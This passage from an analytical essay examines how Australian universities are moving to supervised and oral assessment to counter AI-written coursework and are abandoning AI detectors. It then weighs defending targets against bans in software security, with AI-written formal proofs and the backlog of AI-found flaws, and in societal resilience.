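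### The 2026 reforms in Australia

UNSW's new policy took effect on 1 June 2026. From January 2027, each learning outcome of a degree must have at least one secure assessment somewhere in the programme. A student who fails the only secure assessment for an outcome fails the course, regardless of their other marks.

The policy limits supervised exams to cases where an exam is the best way to check an outcome at a key point in the degree, or where an accrediting body requires one. UNSW clearly isn't trying to keep students away from AI, since it also expanded ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities, to 80,000 students, staff and researchers, according to iTnews' *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating*.

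UNSW's *Assessment and Progression Policy Information Sheet* calls complying with TEQSA's requirements an urgent priority. TEQSA, the regulator that blocks essay mills, is therefore also pushing universities to make what the mills sell less useful.

The University of Melbourne's *Assuring learning at Melbourne* requires at least half the marks in a subject to come from secure assessment, unless the degree adopts a secure design across the whole programme.

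A rule about marks alone can let a student pass while knowing very little. Suppose the pass mark is 50, and a student gets 90 for AI-written coursework and 10 in the exam, each worth half the total. The average is 50, so the student passes. Requiring students to pass the secure task as well prevents this. The University of Sydney does this for honours students, who must pass an oral exam even if it carries no marks.

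The University of Queensland introduced its secure assessment policy earlier in 2026. It annoyed students by holding some oral exams at night and at weekends, according to IT之家's *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (2026), a Chinese article based on Guardian reporting. The Sydney Morning Herald (2026) reported that students could have exams on Sundays and late on Fridays, an arrangement the university regarded as interim.

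In July 2026 the Australian National University (ANU) was still consulting its staff on three options. One would divide assessments into secure and insecure. Another, which looks much weaker, would ask students to declare where they had used AI. Ansari cites a study of a British business school where 74% of students did not complete a mandatory declaration.

Schools are making similar changes. A new rule in New South Wales limits schools to one take-home task for the final school certificate, worth at most 15% of the school-based assessment, according to the NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026).

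### Does it work?

The most direct evidence comes from a Norwegian management course. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (Brattli, Utne and Lynch, 2026) compared the grades of 1,066 students over five years. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and could use any resources, including AI. In 2025, students took it under supervision, without books or the internet. The course content, grading criteria and lead examiner stayed the same.

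The failure rate rose from between about 3% and 6% in the earlier years to 18.4% in 2025. Fewer students got Bs and Cs, but the share getting As hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if AI had been helping weaker students to pass.

Another possible explanation is that the new exam was harder. Students no longer had their notes or chatbots, and they worked under time pressure in an exam hall. The researchers therefore claim only an association.

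The earlier results are another reason for caution, since few students failed the exam in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If AI were the main reason for the low failure rate in 2024, the rate should have been much higher before ChatGPT. A large part of the increase in 2025 may therefore be due to the change of format, or to students having learned less. Either way, passing the take-home exam was weak evidence that a student could manage without help.

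Relying on AI can also leave students worse prepared for a supervised exam. Ansari describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye. Students given unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control group in practice, but about 17% lower in an exam without AI. Those who used a tutoring version with safeguards did even better in practice, and their exam scores did not drop. A student who expects a supervised exam therefore has a reason to choose the safer product, but one who only hands in homework may not.

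No study appears to have measured whether secure assessment reduces contract cheating. Research on assessment design for AI is also limited. Only five of the 27 sources Ansari reviewed on the subject were empirical studies, and most of the rest were proposals or arguments.

Still, secure tasks such as oral exams should bring some benefit, because a student can't pass them with a ghostwritten essay. They mainly help a university decide who passes. A student who can pass them can also use AI to get better marks on the open tasks, so the university may know that its graduates are competent without knowing which of them deserved the highest grades.

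### What it costs

A 15-minute oral exam for each of 500 students takes one examiner 125 hours, not counting preparation and breaks. Supervised written exams are easier to run for many students, and the University of Western Australia (UWA) had about 98,000 sittings in 2025. But they need rooms and supervisors, and ANU warns its lecturers that the security required for on-campus exams may not be sustainable with limited resources.

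Designing a good exam also takes time. The University of Queensland's *Designing and securing assessment* describes a supervised exam for first-year classes of more than 500 students, in which students apply their knowledge in unfamiliar contexts. The guide rates the time required as high.

Some students may find the new tests harder to attend or complete. One ANU lecturer called the university's response "hysterical" and said it could undo progress on inclusion, particularly for disabled students and those who care for relatives. A student who looks after a parent, for example, can write an essay at midnight but may be unable to attend an oral exam on a Saturday. Less than two weeks before the semester began, the lecturer's college had issued new guidance encouraging in-person exams, with almost no training for staff.

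Oral exams can also disadvantage students working in a second language. A university can let them show the same reasoning in another supervised format, such as a written response to a scenario. UNSW adjusts assessments to fit a student's individual learning plan, and Queensland said it was developing alternatives for students with particular needs. These accommodations are worthwhile, but they add to the staff's work.

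The University of Newcastle in New South Wales warns against relying heavily on exams because they are not "a supportive educational experience". Will Bateman, an ANU law professor, supports tighter security but does not want everyone back in a hall writing by hand. He argues for investing in secure exam equipment instead.

Supervision can fail too. Cheating rings already sell hidden cameras and earpieces, and smart glasses can combine a camera with an AI assistant. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) said wearable AI had dealt a "death blow" to exams as we know them, and that banning the devices would not solve the problem. That seems too pessimistic, because a university can inspect glasses at the door of an exam room, which it can't do in a student's bedroom. An oral examiner can also ask unexpected follow-up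 questions and watch the student respond. But searching candidates adds to the cost of supervision, and staff will miss some devices.

These burdens fall on all students, including those who have never cheated. *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem* (Borek, 2026) argues that heavy, inappropriate AI use "remains a minority behaviour" and that universities should adjust without panicking. Borek is a director at Turnitin, which sells assessment software, but the claim may be true. In a 2026 British survey that Ansari cites, 94% of students used AI for assessed work, but that could include legitimate uses such as having a difficult concept explained. Even if only a minority use AI heavily and inappropriately, a lecturer cannot tell from an essay which students they are.

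### Why universities gave up on AI detectors

A reliable detector would let universities keep take-home essays and investigate only suspicious ones, but early detectors performed poorly in tests. Ansari cites a 2023 study of 14 detectors in which none reached 80% accuracy. Another study from that year found that detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-written. Newer detectors may be better at recognising unedited AI text, but humanisers can still defeat them, as the test of Undetectable AI showed.

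Even a small error rate can cause a lot of harm at a large university. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing will cast suspicion on 100 of every 10,000 honest essays. Neither the student nor the university can easily prove whether the detector is right. In an ordinary plagiarism case, a marker can compare the essay with the source it copied, but a detector provides only a score.

Accurate detectors can also mislead staff, because when the software flags a few essays, markers may wrongly assume that the others are free of AI. Partly for this reason, some assessment researchers want universities to change the task instead of searching for better detectors.

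Curtin University in Perth switched off Turnitin's AI detection on 1 January 2026 and does not allow staff to use other companies' detectors. It also advises staff not to prohibit AI in unsupervised work, because they can't reliably detect it. Chopra reports that universities in the United States are also turning away from detectors. Future Campus' *From Compass to Map* (2025), by the people who wrote TEQSA's guidance on assessment, advises Australian universities against a "technological arms race of detection".

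Of the 55 policy documents Ansari examined, 23 took a position on detectors. Sixteen rejected them, five allowed the results only as an indication, and one relied on locked-down or supervised conditions instead. United Arab Emirates University was the only institution that required staff to use detectors. Policy is clearly moving away from detectors, but the sample can't show what share of universities have abandoned them, because it leans towards Britain, includes nine documents from one university and covers some publishers.

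Some British universities have gone further. Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their Turnitin contracts, according to Times Higher Education's *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount* (2026). Those contracts also cover ordinary plagiarism checking, so the decisions were not only about AI detection.

Guy Curtis, whose team estimated how many Australian students cheat, disagrees with the strict division into secure and open tasks. He wants a third kind of task, in which students can use AI within limits and detectors are one source of evidence among several. Such a rule would suit many assignments. It could, for instance, allow help with grammar but not with the argument. But if staff can't tell who has broken the rule, students who follow it may get lower marks than those who don't.

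### Protecting software from attackers

Governments cannot recall the open-weight models that hackers already use, just as universities cannot cut off students' supply of essays. But hackers still need a weakness in the system they want to break into. If the system's owner removes that weakness, the attack fails whichever model the hacker uses.

AI can help defenders do this. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that, in a project with its partner Theorem, its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude sometimes fixed bugs before writing the proofs.

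Ordinary testing runs a program on some inputs, while a proof can cover every input within stated limits. A separate program checks each step of the proof. One such proof showed that single-threaded test programs built from a library could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The programs could still have other kinds of flaws.

Such proofs used to take too much labor for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). If AI greatly reduces that labor, defenders could remove whole classes of weakness before anyone exploits them.

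Finding individual flaws is now much easier than fixing them. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

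The figure may understate progress, since some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the list. The backlog is still worrying. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Users then have to install the fix. Until they do, an attacker with a similar model may need to find only one of the same flaws.

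AI that writes and tests fixes could reduce the backlog, and so could paying maintainers. Simply finding more flaws could make it worse.

### How far can resilience go?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for protecting targets. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society can withstand an attack or accident and recover from it, for example because its hospitals keep backups and can work without computers for a few days.

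The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast it affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They therefore want to reform institutions rather than defend the status quo or assume that superintelligence will soon remake everything.

The case for resilience is strong where bans do not fully cut off supply. A hospital with good backups is better protected whether an attacker uses a downloaded model, a stolen account or no AI at all, and it does not have to identify the attacker's supplier first.

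But slow institutions also make defence harder. A hospital may take years to replace old software, while a criminal group can try a new model the day it comes out. Slow adaptation may give society more time before AI transforms the economy, but it won't necessarily delay attacks.

A more serious objection is that some harms are very hard to defend against after they begin. A new pathogen could spread widely before doctors recognised it, and a vaccine could take months to develop and distribute. Better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would help, including against natural outbreaks, but people could still die before the response caught up.

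| Harm | How to protect the target | Can protection replace a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| **Bought or AI-written coursework** | Make students pass supervised tasks | Largely, for deciding who passes |
| **Attacks through software flaws** | Fix flaws, install the fixes and keep backups | Partly, where owners maintain their systems |
| **Fake nudes** | Remove the images quickly | No |
| **Biological attack** | Detect outbreaks early and prepare vaccines and equipment | No |

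Protection can replace a ban when the defender controls what the attacker wants and can tolerate an occasional failure. Universities meet both conditions. They award the degrees, and if one student manages to cheat with smart glasses, they can improve their checks before the next exam.

A person targeted with a fake nude has much less control, because the attacker needs only an ordinary photograph and most people can't keep every picture of themselves private. Removing the fake may limit the humiliation but can't undo it. For this kind of harm, restricting the tools is still worthwhile even if some users find others.

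A single biological attack could do too much harm for society to rely on learning from its failures. This makes the case much stronger for withholding a model that could give someone the help they need to carry out such an attack. Resilience is still necessary, because another developer might release a similar model or an attacker might succeed without one.

Cyberattacks fall in between. A company can recover from many break-ins, but an attack on a hospital can put patients in danger before anyone restores the computers. Because 4,866 reports are already waiting, delaying the release of a model that is very good at finding flaws would help only if somebody also provided the people and money to fix them.
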